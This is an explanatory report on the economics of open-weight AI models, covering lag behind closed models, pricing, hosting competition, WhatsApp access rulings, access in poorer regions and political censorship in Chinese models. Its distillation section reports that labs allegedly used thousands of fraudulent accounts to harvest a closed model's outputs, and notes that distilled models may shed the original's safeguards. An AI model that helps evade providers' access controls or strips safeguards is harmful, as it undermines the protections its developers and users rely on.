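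MiniMax's terms don't fit either reading well, because they also apply to app makers that don't compete with it. A start-up that builds on M3 needs permission once it earns about $1.7 million a month. By then the start-up may have fine-tuned and tested the model and designed its product around it, so MiniMax could charge almost as much as switching would cost. A start-up that expects to grow should agree on a price with MiniMax before it starts building, or choose a model under Apache 2.0.

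## Do open weights make the market for AI applications more competitive?

An app maker can turn down a high price for one model only if another would do the job nearly as well for less. How much open weights help competition therefore depends first on how far the best open models trail the closed ones.

### Measuring the lag

The lag is how long the best open-weight model trails the first closed model to reach the same score. Raschka took his scores from an index that puts models from different years on one scale. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a lag of 93 days, scored 337, and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, with a lag of 177 days, scored 323.

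A lag calculated this way grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. If the next leading open model came out 100 days later, the lag would average 64 + 50 = 114 days over that period, or nearly four months. Hugging Face gives a range of two to five months, which is appropriate because the lag changes so much between releases.

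Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the daily lag averaged four months from 1 January to 28 May 2026. Its scores combine many benchmarks and are uncertain, so it recalculated them many times from random samples of the results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5 per cent of those recalculations. The average rose to six months when Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, which is closer to Raschka's rule.

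The fairest comparison is therefore between a lag of six months in early 2026 and one of three months in December. The drop may be real, since Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro both came out after May, but the two calculations also use different indices. Both figures are probably too low. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and that closed labs do not always release their most capable models.

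Mozilla found that open-weight models lag closed models by 4.4 months in the length of task they can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. That length has been doubling every 5.5 months for closed models, so they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can (2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74).

For many consumer apps, such as one that suggests dinners, a lag of a few months hardly matters. The gap between open and closed models is larger in work with very long documents. In one test of finding several facts in a million tokens of text, Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 per cent and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41. Mozilla reports that Claude Fable 5 leads Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points on a test of professional work, which on the usual Elo scale means graders would prefer Claude's work about 63 per cent of the time.

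### What customers paid in 2025

Open models were already fairly close substitutes for closed ones in 2025, yet most paying customers chose closed models. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) studied OpenRouter's daily records from May to September 2025. Closed models handled about 80 per cent of tokens and brought in 96 per cent of the revenue. In the week of 14 September, customers spent $2.7 million on Anthropic's models and $76,000 on DeepSeek's.

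Closed models cost about six times as much as open ones on average, weighted by use. In the summer months, the average price per million input tokens was $1.86 for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, a difference of about eight times. The open models in use scored about 90 per cent as high as the closed ones on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions.

Nagle and Yue then estimated how much money customers had lost by not switching to open models. For each closed model in use, they looked every week for an open model that was cheaper and scored higher. GPT-4.1, for example, cost $2.00 per million tokens and scored 0.67 on GPQA, while Alibaba's Qwen 235B cost $0.18 and scored 0.75. They did this with four benchmarks and three rules for choosing the replacement. Switching would have saved OpenRouter's customers between 57 and 80 per cent of their spending, with a median of 70.6 per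 cent. The median implies savings of $24.8 billion on an estimated $35.1 billion of spending across the whole market in 2025.

The $35.1 billion estimate of the year's spending is shaky. OpenRouter accounts for only about 1 per cent of the market, so Nagle and Yue started from the investment firm Menlo Ventures' estimate of $8.6 billion for the first half of the year and assumed exponential growth. That puts spending in the second half at $26.5 billion, about three times as much as in the first. If spending had stayed level, the year's total would be $17.2 billion and the saving about $12 billion.

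The calculation also assumes that customers care only about price and benchmark scores. Nagle and Yue acknowledge this, and treat the sum as the value that customers place on everything else. Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* points out that the estimate leaves out the cost of switching, which is part of that value. A company may have built its tools around one model, or find it easier to satisfy its lawyers with a well-known supplier. Comparing prices per token can also mislead, because a model that writes twice as many tokens to reach an answer costs twice as much per answer at the same token price. The estimate also assumes that hosts could have taken on several times their usual traffic without raising prices.

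Some of the saving has little to do with openness, because customers could also have switched to a cheaper closed model. Nagle and Yue considered what would happen if open models disappeared and their users switched to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. Those users would have paid only $350 million to $1.23 billion more in total, because companies such as Google sell small closed models cheaply.

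That second estimate leaves out any pressure that open models put on the prices of closed models. Nagle and Yue think such pressure is likely, but prices within each model family barely moved during the months they studied. If open models were holding down closed-model prices in 2025, the effect was mainly on the prices of new models.

### The reversal of 2026

Customers moved quickly to open-weight models. Vercel hosts web applications and passes their requests to AI models. Its figures, reported by Gillin, show that the share of its token traffic going to open-weight models rose from 7 per cent in December 2025 to 56 per cent in August 2026. On OpenRouter, open models came to handle more than two thirds of tokens. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most used models there in August were open, and seven of those eight were Chinese.

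On 3 August, DeepSeek took first place for weekly requests on OpenRouter from Google, which had held it for 51 weeks. Google's requests had tripled in a year, but DeepSeek's had grown more than twelvefold.

Better models are part of the explanation. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek R1, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic rich. They exaggerate about R1, which Tencent was testing in WeChat search within weeks of its release, but the later models are clearly useful for much more. Price also matters more when software agents work for hours and use millions of tokens. Dhruv Amin, whose company makes an app-building tool, told Gillin that firms using the most expensive models for everything were paying for far more than they needed.

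Open models can account for most tokens but only a small share of revenue. If closed models cost six times as much per token, open models with 56 per cent of the tokens would account for 0.56/(0.56 + 6 × 0.44) = 17.5 per cent of the revenue. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion in August 2026, well above Nagle and Yue's estimate for the entire API market in 2025.

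Like OpenRouter, Vercel counts only the traffic that passes through it, so neither company's figures include direct customers of OpenAI or Anthropic, or people who use the ChatGPT app. In these figures, developers who can switch easily now often choose open models, but that doesn't mean most people's chatbots run on them.

### Many hosts, one set of weights

Open weights lower prices mainly by letting several companies sell the same product. In September 2025, Nagle and Yue found 16 hosts offering DeepSeek V3 through OpenRouter. Only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4 had five sellers, but all charged the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it.

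Suppose a host rents a server with eight processors for $24 an hour, and the server produces 10,000 tokens a second across all customers. That is 36 million tokens an hour, at a cost of 67 cents per million. If the server is idle half the time, the cost doubles to $1.33. A company with exclusive rights to the model might charge $5. If anyone can host it, a second company can offer $4, a third $3, and the price keeps falling until it barely covers the $1.33 and the host's other expenses. Hosts can then gain customers only by wasting less of their processors' time, using better software or accepting a smaller profit.

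In Nagle and Yue's data, open models with more hosts tended to be slightly cheaper. The correlation between the number of hosts and the logarithm of the price was −0.23, so the number of hosts accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in log price. Model size probably matters far more, because a small model is cheap to run even if it has a single host.

For an app maker, the price difference can decide what kind of business is possible. At list prices, the dinner app's 480 million output tokens a month would cost about $2,100 with GLM-5.2 and $24,000 with Claude Fable 5. That is 21 cents or $2.40 a month for each of its 10,000 daily users. A free app with a few adverts might cover the first amount but would struggle to cover the second. Even without open weights, the dinner app's makers could avoid the $24,000 bill by choosing a small closed model.

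The discount is smaller for the strongest open models. Mozilla found in September 2026 that Kimi K3 cost 30 per cent as much as Claude Fable 5, and that the best open model cost 60 per cent as much as the closed leader. Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters, so it needs a lot of hardware, and its licence lets its developer, Moonshot, demand a share of larger hosts' revenue. Competition between those hosts cannot remove that charge, because it adds to the costs of all of them.

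An open model's price can also rise. On 16 August 2026, less than two weeks after DeepSeek took first place on OpenRouter, it raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level. Mozilla called this the first increase in an open model's list price. Suppose DeepSeek had charged 50 cents per million tokens, and the cheapest rival hosting the same weights needed $1.20 to cover its costs. DeepSeek could then charge up to $1.20, or 2.4 times as much, without losing customers to that rival. If DeepSeek charged $2.30, the rival could charge $1.30 and win its customers.

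DeepSeek may have been selling below cost to attract customers, or it may have run short of processors. In either case, open weights limit how much DeepSeek can charge for a model it has already released, but they don't force it to keep subsidising users, so an app maker that bases its prices on a developer's introductory rate is taking a risk.

According to Mozilla, the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell to about one sixtieth of its original level over 45 months, which means it halved roughly every seven and a half months. Open weights contributed to this fall, but so did better chips, smaller models and competition among the closed labs.

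### Why a free model may not become a product

Many developers who try open models never launch anything with them. In a survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79 per cent of developers used open models, 71 per cent used closed ones, and half used both. But open models made it into live products 12 percentage points less often than closed ones.

If 60 per cent of developers who use closed models have one in production, and 48 per cent of those who use open models do, then among 100 developers, 43 would have launched something with a closed model and 38 with an open one, even though more had tried an open model.

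Only 17 per cent of respondents complained that open models performed too poorly. After the cost of computing, the most common complaints were security, privacy or legal compliance (26 per cent), maintenance (24 per cent) and the complexity of deployment (23 per cent). Developers who had given up on open models were no more likely than current users to complain about cost or compliance, but they were more likely to name operational problems, such as keeping the system running. Mozilla concludes that the tools are to blame, and notes that open models lag in production at large companies as well as small ones.

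That is probably right but incomplete, because free weights also attract people who only want to experiment. A student who tries Qwen on a laptop for a weekend counts as a user but never planned to launch a product. Such users may account for some of the 12-point gap, and better tools would not close that part.

Even when a host runs an open-weight model for its customers, closed labs have an advantage with cautious buyers because they usually include security and privacy assurances. Mozilla lists security audits, terms that meet US health-privacy law, and promises not to keep customers' data. A host can offer these too, but it has to pay for them, which narrows the price difference between it and the closed labs.

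### Chips, clouds and brokers

Competition among hosts reduces their profits but does little to reduce those of a supplier they all depend on. Suppose processors account for 60 cents of every dollar a host charges. If Nvidia raises its prices by 20 per cent, every host's costs rise by 12 cents per dollar of sales. Because no host can avoid the increase, hosts pass most of it on to app makers. Only other chips can limit Nvidia's prices, so the price of open models depends partly on AMD's processors and the ones Google and Amazon design for themselves.

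Large cloud companies have a different advantage because they already store many businesses' data. A business that keeps its customer records with Amazon will find it easiest to use a model there, even if ten smaller hosts offer the same model for less. Moving the records takes time, and every new supplier needs a contract and a security check.

Brokers make switching easier, but they also influence which hosts get business. OpenRouter normally divides requests for an open model among its hosts and favours the cheaper ones. In November 2025 it added 5.5 per cent to what customers paid. The payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter in August 2026, for a reported $7.5 billion according to Gillin. App makers can easily leave OpenRouter and deal with a host directly, which limits what Stripe could charge. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face worries some developers more, but anyone can put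 copies of the weights on another site if the licence allows it.

Access to users is much harder to replace. A start-up with a cheap and capable model still has to persuade people to install another app, while Meta can put an assistant in front of everyone who opens WhatsApp.

### Rival chatbots in WhatsApp

Until January 2026, people could also talk to other companies' assistants in WhatsApp, including ChatGPT, Perplexity and two smaller ones, Luzia and Poke (Ribera, 2026, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*). These companies used the WhatsApp for Business API, the interface that airlines and shops also use to answer customers.

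Meta changed the terms on 15 October 2025. According to PPC Land (2026), the new terms banned general-purpose assistants when AI was the main product, but let a business use AI as a secondary part of its service. The ban applied to newcomers at once and to existing assistants from 15 January 2026. A start-up could download Llama from Meta and build a general-purpose assistant on it, but could not offer that assistant on Meta's messaging service.

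Italy's competition authority had been investigating Meta since July over the prominence Meta gave its own assistant in WhatsApp (AGCM, 2025). It added the new terms to the case in November and imposed interim measures, which are temporary orders that apply during an investigation. The European Commission opened its own case in December, and Brazil's competition authority suspended the terms there in January.

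In March Meta let rival assistants back onto WhatsApp for a fee. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports that Ribera, who is in charge of EU competition policy, said rivals could not sustain a fee that high, but gave no figures. On 9 June 2026, the European Commission announced an order requiring Meta to restore the old terms, with free access, within five working days (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The Commission had imposed interim measures only once before under the current rules, against the chip company Broadcom in 2019. To impose them, it needs signs of an infringement and an urgent risk of harm that it could not repair later.

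Meta objected that the order would let "OpenAI and some of the largest companies in the world" use a paid product for free, at the expense of European businesses that pay for it. The objection has some merit, because the order doesn't distinguish between OpenAI and a start-up. But Meta's own earlier terms already let assistants send service messages for free. These are replies to someone who wrote first, and they make up nearly all of what an assistant sends. The Commission is also right that a final decision might come too late. During a long investigation, people could get used to Meta AI, and a company like Luzia might close.

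A fee that covered WhatsApp's costs would have addressed Meta's complaint without shutting anyone out. The Commission chose free access, which is simpler to enforce because nobody has to calculate those costs.

*Italy regulator drops investigation into Meta's WhatsApp AI bot* (Armellini, 2026) reports that Italy closed its case on 8 June because the Commission had extended its own investigation to Italy. Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to its law firm, Slaughter and May. The Commission published the full decision in October. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified the ban and that the fee had restored real access. The order lasts until the Commission decides the main case, or until June 2029 at the latest.

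The order helps assistant makers whether their models are open or closed. It may matter more to a small company that builds on open weights than to OpenAI, which can reach users through its own well-known app.

### When a sponsor stops releasing

An app maker can keep using its copy of an open model even if the company that released it never releases another. But a model that was 95 days behind the frontier at release, as Kimi K3 was, would be about 15 months behind a year later. The app maker's main protection is that it can switch to another company's model.

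Switching to another base model is often cheaper than one might expect. The makers of the dinner app could train a new model on the recipes they have already paid people to check. Cursor would lose more by switching because it spent heavily on continuing Kimi's training. App makers that keep their examples and tests separate from any one model are in the best position to switch.

Sponsors also change course, some toward open releases and some away from them. While Meta was turning away, Baidu went from no releases on Hugging Face in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, and Hugging Face also lists MiniMax among the companies that moved from closed models to open ones. Lambert (2026) wrote in February, in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, that every four to six months a new open model set off talk that the gap with closed models was closing. The most recent of these models had all been Chinese,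 while the earlier ones had nearly always been Meta's.

That is a weakness, because one political decision could affect many sponsors at once. theCUBE Research found that China's largest open release in each of the first seven months of 2026 had between about 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters. The largest American release had fewer than 130 billion in five of those months. If Beijing had told its companies in July to keep their best models in China, app makers would have had few replacements of that size. They have more now that Meta, Mistral and Amazon have released large models, but switching from Kimi K3.1 Pro to Ergo would still mean accepting a model about three months further behind.

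### The dispute over distillation

The closed labs say some of this competition is unfair. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using those answers to build a competing model. In February 2026 Anthropic, which does not sell access to Claude in China, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

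The labs argue that a copier avoids most of the cost of research. If each of those 16 million answers had 1,000 tokens, they would have cost about $400,000 in total at the March price of Claude Opus 4.6, $25 per million tokens. A closed lab spends far more on the experiments, annotators and failed training runs needed to produce such answers. If rivals can buy the result so cheaply and sell it at the cost of computing, the lab may be unable to recover what it spent, and it will have less reason to invest in the next model. The labs also argue that a distilled model can gain an ability without the original model's safeguards.

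Defenders of distillation, including the signatories of the July 2026 open letter, reply that it is an ordinary technique. Meta, for example, used it on its own model to make Muse Glimmer. Defenders can also point out that the closed labs trained on books and websites without asking most of the owners, and that a ban on building competitors protects a seller from rivals that would lower its prices. Copyright may not help the labs, since no human wrote their models' answers. DeepSeek has denied deliberately training R1 on answers from OpenAI's models, though it accepts that web pages in its training data contained some.

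Creating thousands of false accounts to get around a ban is hard to defend, whatever one thinks of distillation. But a general prohibition of distillation would also affect small developers who pay for a model and use its answers to train a narrow one of their own. Terms that forbid only "competing" models leave those developers unsure whether theirs are allowed. The makers of the dinner app could avoid this uncertainty by drafting their recipes with GLM-5.2, which has an MIT licence.

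It is unclear how much distillation has contributed to the short lag. DeepSeek needed only about 800,000 examples to turn Qwen and Llama into capable reasoning models, so the 13 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to MiniMax could have made a large difference. The 150,000 or so attributed to DeepSeek probably mattered much less. If access to Claude's answers were the main reason that open models keep up, the lag should have grown once Anthropic began to look for and close accounts used for distillation. Instead, by Raschka's measure, the lag at release fell from 130 days for DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 to 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. Either the closed labs have not stopped the copying, or Moonshot no longer depends on it.

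## Who gains access to AI through open weights, and who is still left out?

Cheaper and better open models mostly help people who already have a good phone, an internet connection and a widely spoken language. Open weights can also help people who lack one of these. They can lower the price of an app, let it work without a connection, keep private data on the user's device, or let a community adapt a model to a language or trade that no company serves. An app may offer only some of these benefits. DeepSeek's chatbot, for example, is free, but it sends every question to DeepSeek's servers.

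### Free chatbots and missing services

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) puts DeepSeek's market share at 89 per cent in China, 56 per cent in Belarus, 49 per cent in Cuba and 43 per cent in Russia. Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek use is two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions. The figure for China is hard to believe, because ByteDance's assistant Doubao has well over 100 million monthly users there. But the overall pattern makes sense, since OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in any of those four countries.

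Microsoft attributes DeepSeek's spread partly to its open licence. But people who use the chatbot don't need the weights, and a closed chatbot, free and available in the same places, might have spread just as fast. In Africa, Huawei and other Chinese companies also promoted DeepSeek through telecoms firms.

Open weights matter more to local businesses. A company in Minsk that can get the hardware can run DeepSeek or Qwen even though OpenAI won't sell it access. The lower price of open models also helps app makers in poor countries, whose users may have little to spend.

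### Diagnosing cassava without a signal

Farmers in East Africa can point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without an internet connection. The app, PlantVillage Nuru, comes from Penn State University and several agricultural research organisations. Its developers started with MobileNet, a small image model whose weights Google had published, and trained it further on 2,756 photographs that cassava experts had labelled.

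*Accuracy of a Smartphone-Based Object Detection Model, PlantVillage Nuru* (Mrisho, Mbilinyi and colleagues, 2020) found that the app correctly identified symptoms 65 per cent of the time, compared with 40 to 58 per cent for extension officers, who advise farmers, and 18 to 31 per cent for farmers. In a field test on 50 plants, Nuru's accuracy reached 74 to 88 per cent when the user scanned six leaves of each plant, which helps because symptoms may appear on only some leaves. Experts chose those plants and supplied the correct answers, so the test was probably more controlled than ordinary use. A later project in Tanzania and Zambia, *Scaling of digital extension tools (PlantVillage NURU app)*, found that both the app and the officers often misdiagnosed damage from cassava green mites.

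A good diagnosis is valuable because cassava mosaic disease can destroy up to 70 per cent of a crop and spreads mainly when farmers plant infected cuttings. But many farmers who could benefit from Nuru don't use it. Adjéi, Traoré and colleagues (2024), in *Perception and adoption by cassava farmers of the PlantVillage Nuru application*, surveyed 152 farmers and agricultural staff in Côte d'Ivoire and found that 45 per cent had adopted the app. The main obstacles were not having a smartphone (65 per cent) and finding the app difficult to use (41 per cent). The farmers came from the app's registered users, in areas where a project had provided training and phones, so adoption among cassava farmers in general is probably much lower.

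Nuru can work offline, but it isn't private, because it uploads the farmer's photographs when the phone reconnects. Later apps don't always have an offline mode. A Kenyan farmer who uses the related PlantVillage+ told China Daily (2026) that she hoped for an offline version and support for local languages.

### Health data that stays on the phone

People may be reluctant to share their health data. *On-Device Language Models for Privacy-Preserving Stress Prediction* (2026) tested small models that run on a phone and predict stress from between a day and a month of this data. Qwen3-0.6B answered in less than half a second, and the slowest model, Granite-3.3-2B, took about three seconds.

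App makers therefore no longer need to send this data to a server for speed, at least on a phone like the one in the test. A quick prediction can still be wrong. An app maker can also run the model on the phone and upload the data anyway, so users have to trust the app maker not to or check what the app sends.

### Languages with few customers

Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in the far north of New Zealand, has built its own speech recognition for te reo Māori. Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024) describe in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* how the station began with DeepSpeech, an open design from Mozilla, and later moved to software from Nvidia. The station also increased its training data from about 400 hours of audio to 5,000. The model's word error rate, roughly the share of words it gets wrong, fell from 27 to 10 per cent.

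The project needed recordings and language specialists as well as free software. The station had been archiving its broadcasts since 1990, and NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* reports that more than 2,500 volunteers recorded another 300 hours in ten days. Eleven people worked on the project, including language specialists who checked the transcripts.

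Those specialists caught a fault that the error rate didn't reveal. In the station's home region, native speakers pronounce "wh" as "h", so "whakarongo" (to listen) sounds like "hakarongo". After the team added 930 hours of English audio, a new version of the model had a lower error rate but sometimes spelled words as they were pronounced. It turned "whakamua" (forward) into the meaningless "haka mua". The team held the model back until it had fixed this with about 90 hours of recordings rich in regional speech and more than 500 hours of artificial examples that mixed the two languages. A foreign company that looked only at the error rate would probably have released the faulty version.

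Te Hiku licenses its work on stricter terms than those of the software it used. Its licence reserves the data for the benefit of Māori, and The Spinoff reports that it also prohibits using the tools for discrimination or surveillance. These restrictions conflict with the Open Source Initiative's requirement that people be free to use a system for any purpose, but they're a reasonable choice for people who don't want a large company to sell their language back to them.

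A newer project needed far less data. Computer scientist Te Taka Keegan and his colleague Kingsley Eng made a synthetic Māori voice with Piper, an open-source program that runs offline. According to an article republished by Telkom University (2026), they used less than eight hours of good recordings, and the voice had a word error rate of 6.78 per cent. That figure isn't comparable with Te Hiku's, because copying one voice is much easier than understanding everyone who speaks a language. Keegan told 1News that the approach could let each iwi, or tribe, have a voice of its own.

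For text, developers often start with Qwen. In 2025 Sunbird AI, a Ugandan non-profit, used Qwen3 as the base for Sunflower, a pair of models for Ugandan languages. The same year AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, adapted Qwen for Southeast Asian languages after building earlier versions on Llama and Gemma. Both could do this without persuading Alibaba, Qwen's developer, to support those languages.

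### A public model in Switzerland

A government can also pay for the whole model. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, trained Apertus with the national supercomputing centre and released it in September 2025, along with its code and training data. They trained the first version on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. *Apertus* (2025) acknowledges a grant of time on the public supercomputer Alps and help from Lia Rumantscha, which promotes Romansh, a Swiss language with about 60,000 speakers.

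In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) asked bilingual people to rate translations from 0 to 100 without knowing which model had written them. Translating from German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh, the new Apertus model with 8 billion parameters scored 77. Its predecessor scored 52, a Mistral model of the same size scored zero, and the much larger EuroLLM 22B scored 3.5. The raters were members of the development team and their professional contacts, but bias is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

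Extra training on Romansh made the difference. The new model did no better than the old one at Bernese German (34 against 35), and it got worse in some languages spoken farther from Switzerland. An automatic measure compares the letter sequences in a model's translation with those in a human one. On this measure, Apertus fell from 53 to 48 in Tanzanian Swahili, where Google's Gemma 3 12B scored 58. In Serbian written in Cyrillic it fell from 55 to 8, perhaps because the model had begun to answer in Latin letters. Both versions translated very poorly into Maasai, scoring 6 and then 4, so training on data in 1,000 languages did not make the model useful in all of them.

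The 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus scored lower than Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B even on questions about Switzerland, getting 64.6 per cent right against Qwen's 67.9. If Switzerland had only wanted a chatbot that knew Swiss facts, it could have adapted Qwen for much less. Public money instead paid for a good Romansh translator, training data that anyone can inspect, and researchers who know how to build such a model.

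### What each level of hardware can do

Mozilla compared the best models for different hardware on Artificial Analysis' index. The best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the overall leader, and the best for a single graphics processor scored 23 points below. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) puts the top score at 60 in June 2026, so the two models would score roughly 50 and 37. Gemma 4 E4B, which is small enough to run on a phone, scores 5 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemma 4 E4B*).

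The tasks in this table are rough illustrations, because the index doesn't test them directly.

| Hardware | Approximate score | A task it could reasonably handle |
|---|---|---|
| The leading closed model's data centre | 60 | Build a small company's booking system and fix most of its own mistakes |
| One server | 50 | Add a feature to that system, with a programmer checking the work |
| One graphics processor | 37 | Summarise a tenancy agreement and draft a letter to the landlord |
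| A good phone | 5 | Shorten an email or pick out the dates in a message |

The index concentrates on difficult coding, science and office work, which makes the phone model's score look worse than it is. On an older and easier version, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the same model 19 and the largest Gemma 4 model 39.

A single graphics processor is enough for a lot of everyday work. Epoch AI found in 2025 that a gaming processor costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the world's best from six to twelve months earlier, although small models may do better on tests than in real use. But $2,500 is more than twice the average annual income in countries the World Bank classes as low-income. A server with eight data-centre processors can cost several hundred thousand dollars.

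A person's phone also affects which models they can run and how fast. In *From Data to Device* (2026), a German model with 2.7 billion parameters produced 21 tokens a second on an expensive phone chip and 4.4 on a mid-range one. A 200-token answer would take about 10 seconds on the first and 46 on the second. *Less Is More* (2026) describes an app that offers Gemma 4 E2B only on phones with at least 8 gigabytes of memory. Other phones get Qwen3-0.6B, which has about a quarter as many parameters, so people with the cheapest phones get the weaker model.

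An old phone can still be quite good at a narrow task if the user is willing to wait. *Mobile AI Factory* (2026) tested several phones on picking out medical terms from text, and scored them from 0 to 1 for finding the right terms without adding wrong ones. With one second per request, the best possible score ranged from 0.719 to 0.835, depending on the phone. With four seconds, the 2023 Galaxy S23 matched the much newer OnePlus 15 at 0.859, and the 2020 OnePlus 8 Pro reached 0.835. The OnePlus 8 Pro, the oldest phone, has more memory than the S23, but its graphics driver can't run some of the newer software, so memory alone doesn't determine what a phone can do.

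Waiting becomes a bigger problem with models that reason at length before answering. In a test of phone-sized models by Artificial Analysis, Qwen3.5 9B wrote about 14 times as many tokens as Gemma 4 E4B and scored within two points of it. At 20 tokens a second, an answer that takes Gemma 15 seconds would take Qwen about three and a half minutes.

### Do free closed apps already do the job?

Most people who have an internet connection get access to AI through free chatbots rather than by running open-weight models themselves. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* counts more than 1.2 billion people who have used AI tools, while Hugging Face has about 18 million users. People can run a local model without a Hugging Face account, but that hardly explains a difference of more than sixty to one. A free chatbot works on a cheap phone without a download of several gigabytes, and it gives much better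 answers than a model running on the phone could. Companies with closed models also cut prices to win users in poorer countries. In November 2025, for example, OpenAI began offering Indian users a free year of its ChatGPT Go plan.

Closed models can also improve quickly in languages with enough customers. Microsoft reports that GPT-3.5 scored 16 on South Korea's university entrance exam, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. The share of South Koreans using AI rose from 25.9 to 30.7 per cent in the second half of 2025. Better Korean made the chatbots much more useful, though government policy and a craze for cartoon-style pictures also contributed to the rise.

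Companies have little reason to put as much effort into Romansh or te reo Māori, which have few speakers, as into Korean. South Korea has more than 50 million people, many of whom can pay. Peter-Lucas Jones, who runs Te Hiku, complained to Scoop (2024) that Google and other global companies accepted much lower standards of Māori pronunciation and involved no proficient speakers. People also can't use a free app where its owner doesn't offer it or where there is no signal.

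Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) quotes an estimate that about a third of the world's people are offline. Models that run on a user's own device can reach only some of them, because many also lack a suitable phone or reliable electricity. Adapted models may therefore do more good on a server. If a Ugandan company hosts an adapted model such as Sunflower, users need only a basic smartphone and an internet connection.

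### The gap between rich and poor countries

Open models improved rapidly between early 2025 and early 2026, but the gap in AI use between rich and poor regions still grew. In the first half of 2025, 22.9 per cent of working-age people in the Global North used AI, compared with 13.1 per cent in the Global South. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) reports 27.5 and 15.4 per cent for the first quarter of 2026. The gap widened from 9.8 to 12.1 percentage points, although use in the South grew by almost a fifth. Microsoft bases these estimates on data from its own products, adjusted for each country, so they probably miss much offline use.

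Much less is known about the developers who might build local apps. In Mozilla's survey, more developers used open models than closed ones in every listed region except South America and Western Europe. The cost of computing concerned 25 per cent of respondents in Western Europe and 28 per cent in both South Asia and South America. This small gap is weak evidence that poorer regions face little extra difficulty, because the survey reached only people who were already developers and has no category for Africa. The eight regions it lists account for all but two of the 1,411 respondents.

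The gap in skills seems to be larger. In South Asia, 31 per cent of respondents lacked specialised support, compared with 17 per cent in Western Europe. Te Hiku had three decades of recordings and still needed several engineers as well as its language specialists. Many communities whose language has few speakers have neither the staff nor the recordings.

These communities also depend on the sizes and languages that sponsors choose. Google announced *Gemma 4* in four sizes, two of them small enough for phones. Both versions of Apertus 1.5 are too large for most phones, so a Romansh speaker who wants its translations offline will usually need a laptop. The licence allows anyone to distil Apertus into a smaller model, but they would need the money and skill.

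## What do users inherit from the company that trained the model?

An app maker can change a model's name, host and personality and still pass on traits from the company that trained it. Some of these are obvious, such as poor Romansh, which a speaker of the language can notice within a sentence or two. Others are harder to notice because they appear only when someone raises a certain subject or an attacker looks for a weakness.

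### Political slant in Chinese models

Since August 2023 China has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to uphold "core socialist values". *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), an experiment by the Slovak research institute CEIAS, reports that a company must submit 2,000 test questions before launch. The model must handle at least 90 per cent of them acceptably, by refusing or by answering within official limits.

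*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) tested nine models on 145 questions about Chinese politics, asking each question 100 times. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused to answer about 36 per cent of the time and BaiChuan 60 per cent, while no American model refused more than 3 per cent of the time. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. The gap in refusals was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, which suggests that the cause is regulation rather than weak technology, though Pan and Xu stress that they have not proved this.

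In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with the American models GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. To test for slant, CAISI used 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

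That ratio sounds worse than the underlying rates. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives rates of 5 per cent in English and 12 per cent in Chinese for V3.1. In December CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with 7 per cent of party talking points in English and about 26 per cent in Chinese. CAISI had expanded the questions by then, so the two sets of rates aren't comparable. Its 2026 reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 dealt with other matters, mainly capability and security.

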